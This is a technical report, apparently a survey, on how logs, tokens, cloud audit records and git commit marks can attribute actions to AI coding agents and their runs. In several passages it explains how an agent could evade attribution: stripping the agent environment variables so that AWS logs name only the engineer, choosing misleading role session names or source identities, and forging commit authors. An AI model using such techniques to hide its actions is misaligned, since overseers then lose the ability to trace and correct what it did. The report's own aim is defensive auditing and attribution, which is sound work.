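Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, is a standard way to tie an OAuth token to a key, so that a copy from a log is useless on its own. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define the procedure, which for crm-tidy would go like this:

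1. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a DPoP proof, a short statement that contains the public key and that it signs with the private key.
3. The server ties the token to the public key. In a JWT, as WorkOS explains, it does this by adding a SHA-256 thumbprint of the key, in a field called `cnf.jkt`.
4. For each request to the database, the agent signs a new proof that covers the method, the web address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token.
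5. The database checks the signature and confirms that the key and the token hash match the token it received.

A thief who found only the token in a log couldn't complete step 4. But a log that records all headers would also contain the proof. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so someone reading the log in real time might resend the proof to the same address with different contents. The database can prevent this by rejecting any proof ID it has already seen, or by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the server chose. The proof's ID is called `jti`, like the access token's, but it identifies a single request rather than the token.

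The thumbprint is useful in a log because it can outlast any one token. If crm-tidy is a public client (software with no credential of its own), its refresh token stays tied to the same key, so an investigator could follow one thumbprint through a day of short-lived access tokens. But the client chooses the key, and Fett and colleagues stress that DPoP doesn't authenticate the client. An investigator can connect a thumbprint to crm-tidy only if the authorization server keeps a record of which client presented that key.

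If a company creates a new key for every run, the thumbprint identifies the run. *Agent Authenticator* proposes this for agents in the cloud, where each key would last for one task. On a laptop, the agent would use the same key for a service until a person's signed permission expired or someone revoked it, so many runs could share a thumbprint. The paper's author has not built a full implementation.

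### What redaction removes

A simpler policy is to replace everything sensitive with `[REDACTED]`. This protects the secrets that the software recognises but makes them all look the same. If the thief had used a second stolen token, the engineer couldn't have told which requests used which token.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar loss with customers' identities. In 60 of its 240 made-up data tasks, the agent's output contained the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program found all 60 faults in the raw traces. It found none after pattern-based redaction, or after fields known to be sensitive were removed, because it could no longer compare the customer in the request with the customer in the records.

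The redaction also failed to protect the customers. An attacker with a list of 32 possible names could still pick out the right one in 225 of the 240 pattern-redacted traces, partly because some email addresses survived in encoded form. When Xu and colleagues instead used pseudonyms made with a secret key and kept consistent within each task, the program repaired every fault and the attacker's name search failed every time. However, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 traces. The tasks were synthetic and the pseudonyms stood for customers, but the reasoning applies to tokens as well, because an investigator often needs to know only whether two values are the same.

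OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source tools for collecting traces and logs, leaves these decisions to whoever installs it, because it can't determine which data is sensitive in a particular company. Its guidance lists credentials and session tokens as examples of sensitive data, recommends collecting only what serves a purpose, and describes tools that delete, hash or shorten a field. One of them deletes every field that isn't on an approved list. This removes secrets nobody thought of, but it also removes the run identifier unless someone has added it to the list.

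Kenney and colleagues propose a more specific rule that strips authorization headers, cookies, signed links and secrets in web addresses from the log, but keeps the name of the connection, the decision to allow or refuse the request, and the identifiers that link one system's records to another's.

Soei, the logging system that Khan and K S built, removes secrets before it saves anything. Its record of the 45 sessions contained no matches for their credential patterns and was a fifth the size of the original transcripts. It also contained no prompts, messages or command text. An investigator could use it to establish that a run edited a file, but not to find the malicious note that caused the edit. A company that needs both kinds of evidence could keep the full transcripts separately, encrypted and accessible to very few people.

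### When a broker holds the credential

A credential broker keeps the credential away from the agent. The agent asks to use a named connection, such as "customer-db", and the broker adds the credential to the request on its way out. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's broker with 16 checks. Code in the agent's sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub, although they found no credential in its environment, its own request headers or the usual credential files. The credential also didn't appear in the responses from three websites that send back whatever they receive.

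The broker then becomes the main source for attribution. Suppose several agents use one broker, which logs in to the customer database with a single token:

```
broker       11:20:44  agent=crm-tidy  run=23  user=alice@example.com
                       connection=customer-db  decision=allowed
                       request=r-881
customer-db  11:20:44  principal=svc-broker  token_hmac=hmac-sha256:c05d...
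                       action=update  target=customer/6033
                       request=r-881
```

The database's entry names neither Alice nor crm-tidy, as with an MCP server's shared credential, so an investigator needs the request number to find the broker's entry. The token hash doesn't help, because it would be the same for every agent. The 16 checks covered the credential's secrecy, but Kenney and colleagues did not verify that the broker's audit log was complete, which matters more for attribution.

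According to HashiCorp, its Vault software refuses a request if audit logging is on and it can't record the request in at least one log. This helps keep the record complete, but a logging failure can stop every program that depends on Vault, so HashiCorp recommends at least two logs. When Vault gives an agent a secret instead of making the call itself, its log shows that the agent fetched the secret, but any later use appears only in the log of the service that accepted it.

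*Agent Authenticator* proposes a way to make gaps in the broker's own record visible. The broker would record refused requests as well as approved ones, and each record would include a hash of the previous one, so removing an entry would break the chain. Every signed request would also carry the latest hash to the outside service, giving it independent evidence of the chain's state at that moment. Someone with full control of the machine could still stop the broker, but this would leave a detectable gap.

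### Rotation, retention and linking

Companies replace tokens and keys regularly to limit the damage from a leak, so the log records one agent's actions under different identifiers. A new access token has a new hash and a new `jti`, so an agent that gets one every hour appears under 24 values a day. To link these values, the authorization server has to record which tokens came from the same grant. A DPoP thumbprint stays the same across tokens until the client changes its key.

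Replacing an HMAC key causes more trouble, because the same token then produces a different value. A responder with a leaked token has to calculate its HMAC under every key that was in use while the token was valid. The company therefore has to label each log entry with the key's version and keep old keys for as long as it keeps the log. Vault also calculates a separate HMAC for each of its audit logs, so a responder with two logs may need two values. Destroying an old key is reasonable once the retention period has ended, but it would be a serious mistake during an investigation, because nobody could then match a token against the entries made with that key.

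The log's retention period should allow for leaks that nobody notices for months. Lakera advises developers to treat any credential in a published npm package as compromised from the moment of publication, since registry copies are permanent. If a company publishes a package in April and finds the leak in November, a log that goes back 90 days can't show what a thief did with the credential in the first few months.

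The privacy objection to agent identifiers applies to these values too. A plain SHA-256 hash of a token is the same everywhere, so two services that received the token could match their logs. Using a different HMAC key at each service prevents this, and so does a token that only one service accepts. A reused DPoP key would have the same thumbprint at every service, which is a good reason for *Agent Authenticator*'s rule of one key per service. Within a single log, an investigator needs to link entries made with the same credential. A company can limit this linking by changing the HMAC key on a fixed schedule and deciding in advance who may search across the change.

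## What cloud audit logs record when an agent assumes a role

An investigator can use a token hash or a key thumbprint to collect the actions taken with one credential. On the large cloud platforms, though, the credential often belongs to a role instead of a person or program. A role is a named set of permissions that many people and programs can take on temporarily. The platform's log then records the role's name, and it may also record Dana or crm-tidy, depending on how the company set up access.

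The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) has documented this problem in detail. Over five years it has added several fields to its audit log, CloudTrail, to recover the names that are lost when a person or program assumes a role.

### How a role session starts

Suppose Dana's company keeps old customer exports in a bucket, a container for files in AWS's storage service, S3. The company has created a role called `crm-maintenance` that can delete such buckets. crm-tidy runs on Dana's laptop and uses the AWS login it finds there:

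1. crm-tidy sends an `AssumeRole` request to AWS's Security Token Service (STS). It names the role it wants and chooses a name for the session.
2. STS checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role and under what conditions.
3. STS returns temporary credentials, including an access key ID and a secret key.
4. crm-tidy signs its later requests with the secret key, and CloudTrail records them under the role session.

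CloudTrail's entry for the `AssumeRole` request identifies Dana's login as the caller, and its entries for later requests identify the role. An investigator can connect the later entries to the first through the access key ID, which is safe to log because it works only with the secret key. The search gets longer if the agent uses one role to assume another, perhaps in a different AWS account. AWS calls this role chaining.

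If crm-tidy ran on an AWS server instead, it would normally use the role attached to that server, and even the first log entry wouldn't name a person.

### One CloudTrail entry, field by field

crm-tidy now deletes the bucket `old-exports`. Here is a shortened version of the entry, with invented values:

```
userIdentity
  type               AssumedRole
  principalId        AROAEXAMPLE:nightly-cleanup
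  arn                arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/
                     crm-maintenance/nightly-cleanup
  accessKeyId        ASIAEXAMPLE
  sessionContext
    sessionIssuer    Role, userName=crm-maintenance
    creationDate     2026-11-16T01:58:30Z
eventTime            2026-11-16T02:00:07Z
eventName            DeleteBucket
sourceIPAddress      198.51.100.17
userAgent            aws-cli/2.42.7
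requestParameters    bucketName=old-exports
```

The `arn`, or Amazon Resource Name, is AWS's full name for the principal. It ends with the role and the session name. The `sessionIssuer` is the source of the temporary credentials, here the role. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* and AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* define these fields. The caller controls some of them:

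| Field | Who sets it | Can the caller choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | AWS | No |
| `principalId` | AWS sets the role's ID; the caller supplies the session name | The session name only |
| `arn` | AWS, apart from the session name at the end | The session name only |
| `accessKeyId` | AWS | No |
| `sessionIssuer` | AWS | Only by assuming a different role |
| `creationDate`, `eventTime` | AWS | No |
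| `sourceIPAddress` | AWS, from the connection | Indirectly, by connecting through another machine |
| `userAgent` | The caller's software | Yes |

The session name is useful but easy to misread, because the agent can choose it. crm-tidy could call its session `nightly-cleanup`, `run-23` or `dana`, and any of them would look official in the `arn`. An administrator can limit the choice with a trust policy that accepts only certain names. The company could also have a trusted launcher assume the role for each run and put the run number in the session name. CloudTrail's existing fields would then identify the run, provided the agent couldn't assume the role itself under another name.

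AWS's programming tools now record in the user-agent text how a program got its credentials, according to Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* (2025). An investigator could therefore see that a command used credentials from a browser login instead of a server's role. This helps when the software reports accurate information, but it proves little about a thief, who can falsify the text.

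Two other fields, `mfaAuthenticated` and `sessionCredentialFromConsole`, don't prove that a person was present. `mfaAuthenticated` is true if the user passed a second login check, such as entering a code from a phone. The user does this once, and an agent on the same laptop could then use the session. `sessionCredentialFromConsole` marks requests that came from a session in AWS's web console, including those made by an agent driving Dana's browser.

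### Source identity

On 13 April 2021, AWS added a source identity field, which names the user or application behind a role session. AWS (2021) said customers would no longer have to piece together several log entries, possibly from several accounts, to find out who had used a role.

The caller, or the company's login system, supplies the source identity when it assumes the role. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change the value during the session and that it carries over to any further role. A session name doesn't carry over in this way. If crm-tidy used `crm-maintenance` to assume a second role, `archive-admin`, the last entry in each case would contain:

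```
WITHOUT SOURCE IDENTITY
arn              .../assumed-role/archive-admin/job-7

WITH SOURCE IDENTITY
arn              .../assumed-role/archive-admin/job-7
sourceIdentity   dana@example.com
```

If crm-tidy tried to switch to a different source identity at the second step, AWS would refuse the request.

However, AWS does not control what is entered as the source identity. If the trust policy allowed any value, crm-tidy could start a session with Alice's name as the source identity, and CloudTrail would repeat the false name in every later entry. An administrator can prevent this by requiring the source identity to match the caller's user name. The company's login system can also put the source identity in the signed token that it sends to AWS, so the agent cannot choose it.

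CloudTrail doesn't capture source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of a company's user. People also can't use AWS's web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity, which might discourage a company from requiring one everywhere.

Source identity also holds only one value, of up to 64 characters. On Dana's laptop, that value would normally be Dana's name, whether she or crm-tidy ran the command. A company could combine several names in a string such as `dana+crm-tidy+run23`, since AWS permits plus signs. That would answer all three attribution questions, but only if a trusted program built the string.

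### Fields for users and outside companies

Many companies manage their employees' access through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central login service. An application can ask Identity Center for a signed statement about the current user and pass that statement to STS when it assumes a role. AWS calls this trusted identity propagation. In AWS's example of why this is needed, analysts share a role called BusinessAnalytics, and finding out which of them read the data takes extra work.

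With trusted identity propagation, CloudTrail adds an `onBehalfOf` element containing the user's ID and the directory it comes from. This is better evidence than a source identity that the caller supplied, because Identity Center confirms the user's identity. But `onBehalfOf` identifies only the user, so if Dana's reporting application handed the work to an agent, the element would be the same as if the application had done the work itself.

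AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* says that not all AWS services log `onBehalfOf`. AWS (2024) states more precisely that services log it if they use version 1.09 or later of the CloudTrail format. If a record names no user, an investigator can check its `eventVersion` field before concluding that there was none.

The user's ID is a long string of letters and numbers. For Identity Center's own events, such as logins, AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* says the `userIdentity` element no longer includes the readable user name, so an investigator has to look the ID up in the directory. Those events also have a `credentialId`, which AWS describes as the ID of the user's session in its access portal. An investigator can use it to group what happened after one login, but a login can cover a whole day of Dana's work and several agent runs.

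In November 2025, AWS introduced temporary delegation, which lets a customer give a software supplier limited access for a short time, for example to install a product (AWS, 2025). CloudTrail then adds the field `invokedByDelegate`, which holds the supplier's AWS account number.

In AWS's sample entry for this feature, the supplier acts through a role named Alice, so `sessionIssuer` contains `userName: Alice`. An investigator could easily mistake the role for a person and blame Alice for something another company did. Only the account number under `invokedByDelegate` identifies the supplier, and it doesn't show whether an employee, a script or an agent made the request.

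### The November 2026 expansion

In late November 2026, AWS expanded trusted identity propagation to accept more information from a company's identity provider, the system that logs its users in. The identity provider can include extra claims in the token it sends to AWS, and CloudTrail records those claims with the role session. AWS's announcement used software build systems and risk scores as examples. Someone soon tried the same mechanism with agents.

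*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a working demonstration of attribution for agents that run on engineers' laptops, where CloudTrail normally can't distinguish an engineer from the agent. Steele divides the problem into detecting the agent, proving the result to a remote identity provider, and getting it into CloudTrail, the part that the expansion solved.

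Detecting an agent is fairly easy when it isn't hiding. Coding agents identify themselves through environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to each program it starts. Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. These variables identify the agent's session as well as the product, so someone investigating a deleted bucket could find the conversation that led to the deletion.

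Proving the result is harder, because an agent with control of the laptop might alter the detection program to report that it found nothing. Steele addresses this with App Attest, an Apple feature that came to Macs in 2026 with macOS 27. It lets an application produce a signed statement that a server can check to confirm the request came from an unaltered copy.

Put together, a request works like this:

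1. Amp runs an AWS command on the laptop. The command inherits Amp's environment variables.
2. AWS's command-line tool starts Steele's program to get credentials.
3. Steele's program looks for variables that belong to known agents and finds `AMP_THREAD_ID`.
4. It reports this to Steele's identity provider, which can verify that the report came from the genuine program.
5. The identity provider signs a token that names the user, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop.
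6. AWS accepts the token, issues credentials for the role, and includes the token's information in the log.

The resulting entry includes these values, which are real:

```
arn                    .../assumed-role/agent-creds-demo/aidan@amp
onBehalfOf
  subject              aidan
  subjectType          user
transactionContext
  agent                amp
  agent_session        T-01a23088-452b-732d-aa36-8e4103be2f0d
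  device_serial        J67WRH06T2
  agent_evidence       env
eventName              GetCallerIdentity
userAgent              aws-cli/2.42.7 ...
```

This entry records the user, the agent and something close to the run. An Amp thread may cover several tasks if the engineer keeps returning to it, so `agent_session` can be broader than a single run, but it still narrows the search far more than a role name does. The `agent_evidence` field is also useful because it records that the identification is based on environment variables, so readers can judge how far to trust it.

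Steele's program also stores credentials on the laptop so that it doesn't have to request new ones for every command. An agent might pick up credentials obtained for the engineer, and its actions would then appear under the engineer's name alone. To prevent this, the program encrypts the stored credentials with a key in the Mac's protected hardware and ties the encryption to the result of the agent check.

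Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could start the AWS command in a clean environment, without the variables that reveal an agent, and detach the command from the process that launched it. App Attest wouldn't help, because the genuine program would run correctly and find no agent. CloudTrail would then record Aidan and no agent. An engineer should also be able to set `AMP_THREAD_ID` by hand before deleting a bucket, and the entry would wrongly attribute the deletion to Amp.

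Steele built the system to improve operations rather than tighten security, and considers engineers' laptops only partly trustworthy. That aim is reasonable, since most agents that delete the wrong bucket aren't trying to hide. But the system is less suited to one use Steele suggests, a rule that lets a person read certain files but blocks the person's agent, because an agent trying to read the files could evade the check.

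An AI wrote the code for this early demonstration, and Steele hadn't reviewed it closely. The published entry records a single harmless call to STS that returns the caller's identity, so it doesn't establish that every AWS service writes the new fields. Companies will also need to update existing searches, because the older form of `onBehalfOf` identifies the user in `userId`, while Steele's entry uses `subject`.

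### AWS's own services for agents

AWS also runs MCP servers through which agents can call its services. It previewed four in December 2025, and its main one became generally available in May 2026, as InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026) reported. Before forwarding a request, the server sets `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to true and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` to the server's name. These values are more trustworthy than user-agent text because the caller doesn't write them. A company can use them to let agents read but not delete files through the MCP server. The server's name also appears in CloudTrail.

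These values identify the route a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to distinguish AI-driven actions from human ones. If crm-tidy runs an ordinary AWS command in a shell, as many coding agents do, its request has no MCP mark and looks like Dana's. The absence of the mark is therefore no evidence that a person acted, as with a missing Web Bot Auth signature. When the mark is present, it doesn't identify which agent used the server.

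An MCP server's name can also replace details about the original caller in the log. In AWS's sample entry for a request that one of its MCP servers sent to a data-processing service, there is still a field for the role's identity, but the source address, the user agent and the `invokedBy` field all contain the name of the MCP server. An investigator looking for the laptop's address would need the entry for the earlier call to the MCP server, which CloudTrail records separately with the event type `AwsMcpEvent`.

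Even that entry may not help much. Classmethod's *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent* shows one from December 2025, when an agent first connected to the server. The `userIdentity` element was empty, and the user agent was `python-httpx/0.28.1`, the name of a common programming library. The tester had set up the server for AWS's Oregon region but found the log in the Virginia region. AWS may have improved the entries since the preview.

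AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, includes a gateway that passes agents' requests to tools. Teleport, which sells access-control software, wrote in July 2026 that by default the gateway checks that a request has the right structure but doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool. The tool then calls AWS with its own role, so CloudTrail records something like `lambda-service-role` for every user. This is the same shared-credential problem that arises with MCP servers. Teleport recommends passing the user's identity along at each step, as trusted identity propagation does.

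On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a more direct solution, IAM for Agents, which is supposed to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) pointed out the next day that AWS hadn't explained how these identities would relate to existing roles. If an agent uses its identity to assume a role, CloudTrail will need to record both, or the logs won't show the agent's identity once it has assumed the role.

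### Google Cloud

In Google Cloud, a person or program can request short-lived credentials for a service account. Google calls this service account impersonation, but its log can record more than that name suggests. The `principalEmail` field contains the service account. A second field, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, lists the identities that gained access through it, in order. Suppose crm-tidy uses an account called `crm-maintenance`:

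```
ON DANA'S LAPTOP, USING HER LOGIN TO IMPERSONATE THE ACCOUNT
principalEmail                 crm-maintenance@...
serviceAccountDelegationInfo   dana@example.com

ON A SERVER WITH THE ACCOUNT ATTACHED
principalEmail                 crm-maintenance@...
serviceAccountDelegationInfo   (empty)
```

The first entry records Dana's name without anyone having to configure a source identity, but it can't show whether Dana or crm-tidy requested the credentials. If the agent skipped the service account and used Dana's login directly, the entry would contain only her address.

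Google also offers Agent Identity, which gives a deployed agent a principal of its own. A developer can combine this identity with users' credentials. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that runs one query with an employee's authority, uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and leaves email to a separate backend that sends it after approval. Giving each tool only the authority it needs is sensible security, but it spreads one task across several names in the log. An investigator who searched for the employee would find the first query and could miss the rest, unless the developer had passed a shared request number to every tool. An agent's identity belongs to the deployed copy, so all of that copy's runs share the same identity.

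### Microsoft

Microsoft's Entra sign-in logs record when a user or program obtains a token, while the Microsoft 365 audit log records activity in services such as Outlook and SharePoint. Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities, mainly affects the sign-in logs. When an agent with such an identity gets a token, these logs can mark it as an agent.

A sign-in entry shows that crm-tidy received a token, but not whether it deleted a file. The Microsoft 365 entry records the user, the action, the file and, for some services, the identifier of the client application. The two logs can also share a token identifier. If Dana's name appears next to a deletion in SharePoint, an investigator can search the sign-in logs for that entry's token identifier to find which application received the token. This could identify the agent if it had its own registration and didn't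 use a token from Dana's browser.

The token identifier doesn't reliably identify a run, because several runs can use one token and a long run can use several. Copilot's entries in the Microsoft 365 audit log come closer to identifying a run. They can include the user, the agent, the conversation thread and the files that Copilot read, but not the text of the conversation, so an investigator who suspected prompt injection would have to retrieve that from elsewhere.

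Someone reading a Microsoft 365 log can also mistake an agent with its own Entra user account for a person if the entry gives only the account's name. A company can reduce this risk by giving agents' accounts names that are clearly different from employees' names.

### Actions that the default log leaves out

These fields help only if the platform logs the event. AWS CloudTrail records management events, such as creating or deleting a bucket, by default. It records data events, such as reading or deleting a file inside a bucket, only if the customer turns on logging for them, and AWS charges extra for this.

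S3 only deletes empty buckets, so somebody must have emptied the missing bucket, `old-exports`, before crm-tidy deleted it. With the default settings, CloudTrail would record the `DeleteBucket` request but not the thousands of file deletions before it. If crm-tidy had stopped after emptying the bucket, CloudTrail would have no entry explaining the loss of the files. Turning on data events the next morning wouldn't recover the missing history.

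Similarly, Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but for most services customers must turn on the logs that cover access to data. In BigQuery, those logs are on by default. Microsoft 365 records many actions on files and email by default, but customers must separately set up the log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud services.

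CloudTrail's built-in history covers only the last 90 days of management events. AWS tells customers who want an ongoing record, including one of its MCP server's activity, to create a trail, which copies the log to storage they control. CloudTrail also omits a request's parameters if they exceed 100 kilobytes, so when an agent sends a request that large, the log may include the request but not everything the agent asked for.

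| Provider and record | User named? | Agent named? | Run named? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, ordinary role session | Only if the session name includes the user | Only if the role or session name identifies it | Only if the session name includes it | Yes for management events; no for data events |
| AWS, source identity | Yes, if the company puts the user there | Only if the same value includes it | Only if the same value includes it | No |
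| AWS, `onBehalfOf` with Identity Center | Yes, by ID | No | No | No |
| AWS, Steele's use of the expanded feature | Yes | Yes, if the program detects it | The agent's session | No |
| AWS, managed MCP servers | Only if the role session identifies the user | No, only the MCP server | No | Yes for management events |
| Google Cloud, service account | Yes, if the user's login obtained the credentials | Only if the account belongs to one agent | No | Yes for administrative changes and BigQuery; mostly no for other data |
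| Google Cloud, Agent Identity | Not when the agent acts only as itself | Yes | No | The company must deploy the agent with this identity |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in logs | Yes, when the agent acts for a user | Yes, if it has its own identity | No | Yes, but agents need their own identities |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | Yes | Sometimes, through the client application | Copilot's conversation thread only | Yes for most business customers |

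## Authorship, co-author lines and signatures on code written by agents

Cloud logs can record that crm-tidy deleted customer 4182, but not why its code treated an active customer as inactive. If version 2.1 has a fault, an investigator has to find the change that introduced it and learn who or what wrote that change. Most software teams keep this history in Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a commit, with a message and some names. Coding agents now make many commits, often under a developer's name.

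### Five records of one change

Suppose Ravi, the engineer who maintains crm-tidy, asks Claude Code on his laptop to change the rule for dead records. A week later he gives a second job to Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines. Simplified, and with invented values, the two commits look like this:

```
MADE ON RAVI'S LAPTOP
author       Ravi <ravi@example.com>
committer    Ravi <ravi@example.com>
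message      Treat customers with no login for 90 days as dead
             Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
signature    valid, made with Ravi's key
pushed by    ravi        (GitHub's own record, not part of the commit)

MADE BY THE HOSTED AGENT
author       Copilot
committer    (set by the hosted service)
message      Skip customers with open orders
             Co-authored-by: Ravi <ravi@example.com>
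             Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
signature    valid, shown as "Verified"
pushed by    Copilot     (GitHub's own record, not part of the commit)
```

The author is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever created the commit. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies someone else's patch. The lines at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by`, are called trailers. A signature is a code calculated with a private key. When someone pushes (uploads) commits to a hosting platform such as GitHub, the platform checks a credential and can record which account it belonged to.

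| Record | Who sets it | Can anyone type it freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The software making the commit, from its settings | Yes |
| Committer | The same software | Yes |
| Trailers | Anyone who writes or edits the message | Yes |
| Signature | Software with access to a private key | No |
| Account that pushed | The hosting platform, from the credential | No |

A few lines of configuration can change a commit's author and committer. Tietze used environment variables to make Claude Code the author and committer of its own commits (*Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, 2025), and later did the same for OpenAI's Codex (*Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, 2026). Tietze wanted to label the agents' work honestly, but the same variables can be set to any name. The developer's blog safnet (2025) showed this by copying Copilot's identity from a real commit and publishing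 a new commit that appeared to be Copilot's work.

The hosted commit contains nearly all the information needed to answer the three attribution questions. It identifies the person who assigned the task and the software that wrote the code, and it links to the session in which the software did so. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced the link in March 2026. The laptop commit identifies a model but no session. A team could record the session by having Git add a trailer with the agent's session variable, which Steele's program reads for AWS.

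The co-author line lists the agent in the laptop commit, but in the hosted commit it lists the person who assigned the task, who may not have written any of the code. An investigator therefore can't infer from a co-author line how much of the code anyone wrote.

### What a signature proves

Git calculates a signature from the commit's contents, including the names and the message. If somebody later removed the Claude trailer from Ravi's commit, the old signature would no longer match. A valid signature proves that whoever made it had access to the private key and that the commit hasn't changed since, but not that the key's owner wrote or read the code.

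On a laptop, the agent may have access to that key. DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains that Claude Code runs the developer's own copy of Git and follows its configuration. If Ravi has configured Git to sign every commit and his key is unlocked, the agent's commits will have his signature. A hardware key that he must touch for each signature would be better evidence that he was present, although he could touch it without looking at the code.

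A hosted agent's signature is better evidence of which software acted, because the developer doesn't hold the service's key. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026) announced that the agent signs every commit and that GitHub marks these commits as "Verified". A commit attributed to Copilot without this mark should now look suspicious. The forged commit that safnet made in June 2025 had no such mark, but that would hardly have looked suspicious then, because Copilot couldn't yet sign its own commits.

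The software vendor Tenki warns that if a project requires signed commits but not reviews, a hosted agent can add verified code to the main branch with no human involved.

Signatures and trailers can also disappear during ordinary work. On GitHub, a developer usually proposes changes in a pull request, which others can review before merging it. Many projects "squash" the pull request's commits into one new commit when they merge it. The new commit doesn't inherit the old signatures and may also omit the agent's name. Squashing is why work by some cloud agents leaves little trace in commit histories, according to Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*.

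None of this changes the platform's push record, which is separate from the commit. An investigator could use the token hash in GitHub's audit log to check whether a push used the token on Ravi's laptop, but not whether Ravi or Claude Code sent it. A single push can also contain commits from several authors, so knowing which account pushed the code does not establish who wrote it.

### What the main coding agents add by default

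| Agent | Default | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A co-author trailer naming the model | Set `"attribution": false` |
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot as author, the person as co-author, a log link and a signature | GitHub describes these as part of every commit |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Depends on the release | An editor setting |
| Codex on a laptop | The developer's name; a trailer only if an optional feature is on | Set `commit_attribution = ""` |
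| Cursor | A co-author trailer | Cursor Settings > Agents > Attribution |

The trailer that Claude Code adds to a commit contains the name of the model that made it, as VelvetShark described in November 2026. That would help an investigator look for other code written by the same model, but it doesn't identify the version of Claude Code or the instructions it received. Older versions of Claude Code used a different setting to remove the trailer, so a company may be wrong to think it has enforced one policy on every laptop.

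OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* says that Codex's co-author setting takes effect only when the feature `codex_git_commit` is on. The co-author line then credits `Codex <noreply@openai.com>` by default, but the setting accepts any name, and OpenAI's example uses the fictional Jane Doe. Without the feature, a commit that Codex makes on a developer's laptop could look exactly like one the developer made.

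Developers have ordinary reasons for removing these lines. VelvetShark mentions workplace contribution rules and wanting to be the sole author. In a Cursor forum thread, *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a user complained that Cursor had started adding itself without asking, and a reply pointed to the setting that stops it. A missing trailer is therefore weak evidence that someone tried to hide something, and no evidence that a person wrote the code.

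Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A count of Copilot trailers could therefore rise or fall across those releases even if developers' use of Copilot did not change.

### Counting agents by the marks they leave

Researchers have used these marks to measure how much code agents write. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is one of the largest collections, with 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 projects, up to 1 August 2025. Many later studies use its smaller set of about 33,600 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

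Searching for an agent's name can attribute code to the wrong author. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched authors and co-authors for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", ignoring case because agents write the trailer in different ways. But Claude is also a person's name, and when Khosravani and Mockus checked eight commits that a similar author-name search had attributed to Claude, none was the agent's. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that errors can also arise when one agent quotes another's trailer in a comment. That study accepted an agent's distinctive text or a vendor-controlled account as evidence, but never a branch name alone, since users can choose branch names.

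The number of agent commits a search finds can depend heavily on which mark it looks for. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace at once. In the October 2025 data, they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code. A search for Claude Code's own account as author would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. They checked samples by hand and judged every account match correct. For matches on commit messages, they judged 75% correct in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in data from April 2026. The total of 850,157 therefore includes some false matches, and it leaves out any commit with no trace.

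Pull requests and commits also give opposite impressions of how much Codex and Claude Code are used. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits marked as Codex's. A researcher who used only one of these sources would greatly underestimate the use of one of the two agents.

### Recognising an agent without its signature

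If agents write in distinctive ways, an investigator might not need the trailers. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 AIDev pull requests, using 41 measurements of the commits, descriptions and code. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, which combines precision (the share of its identifications that are right) and recall (the share of each agent's pull requests that it finds).

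That test was easier than an investigator's job because the sample included only pull requests from the five agents, with none written by people. Codex made up 65% of the sample. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, the rarest agent in the sample.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) then added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and addressed a problem with the labels. The AIDev dataset identified Copilot and Devin by their accounts, but Claude Code worked under developers' accounts, so the dataset relied on the `Co-Authored-By: Claude` trailer, a line that appeared in all 458 Claude Code pull requests. A classifier could score well on these pull requests just by finding the line used to label them.

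Ghaleb therefore removed the trailers, tool links, standard templates and agents' names before training. The overall F1 score for telling agents apart fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, but the score for Claude Code dropped from 0.72 to 0.45. A classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, and 0.81 when it used only the text of pull requests and was tested on projects it hadn't seen.

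### Why precision falls in a real project

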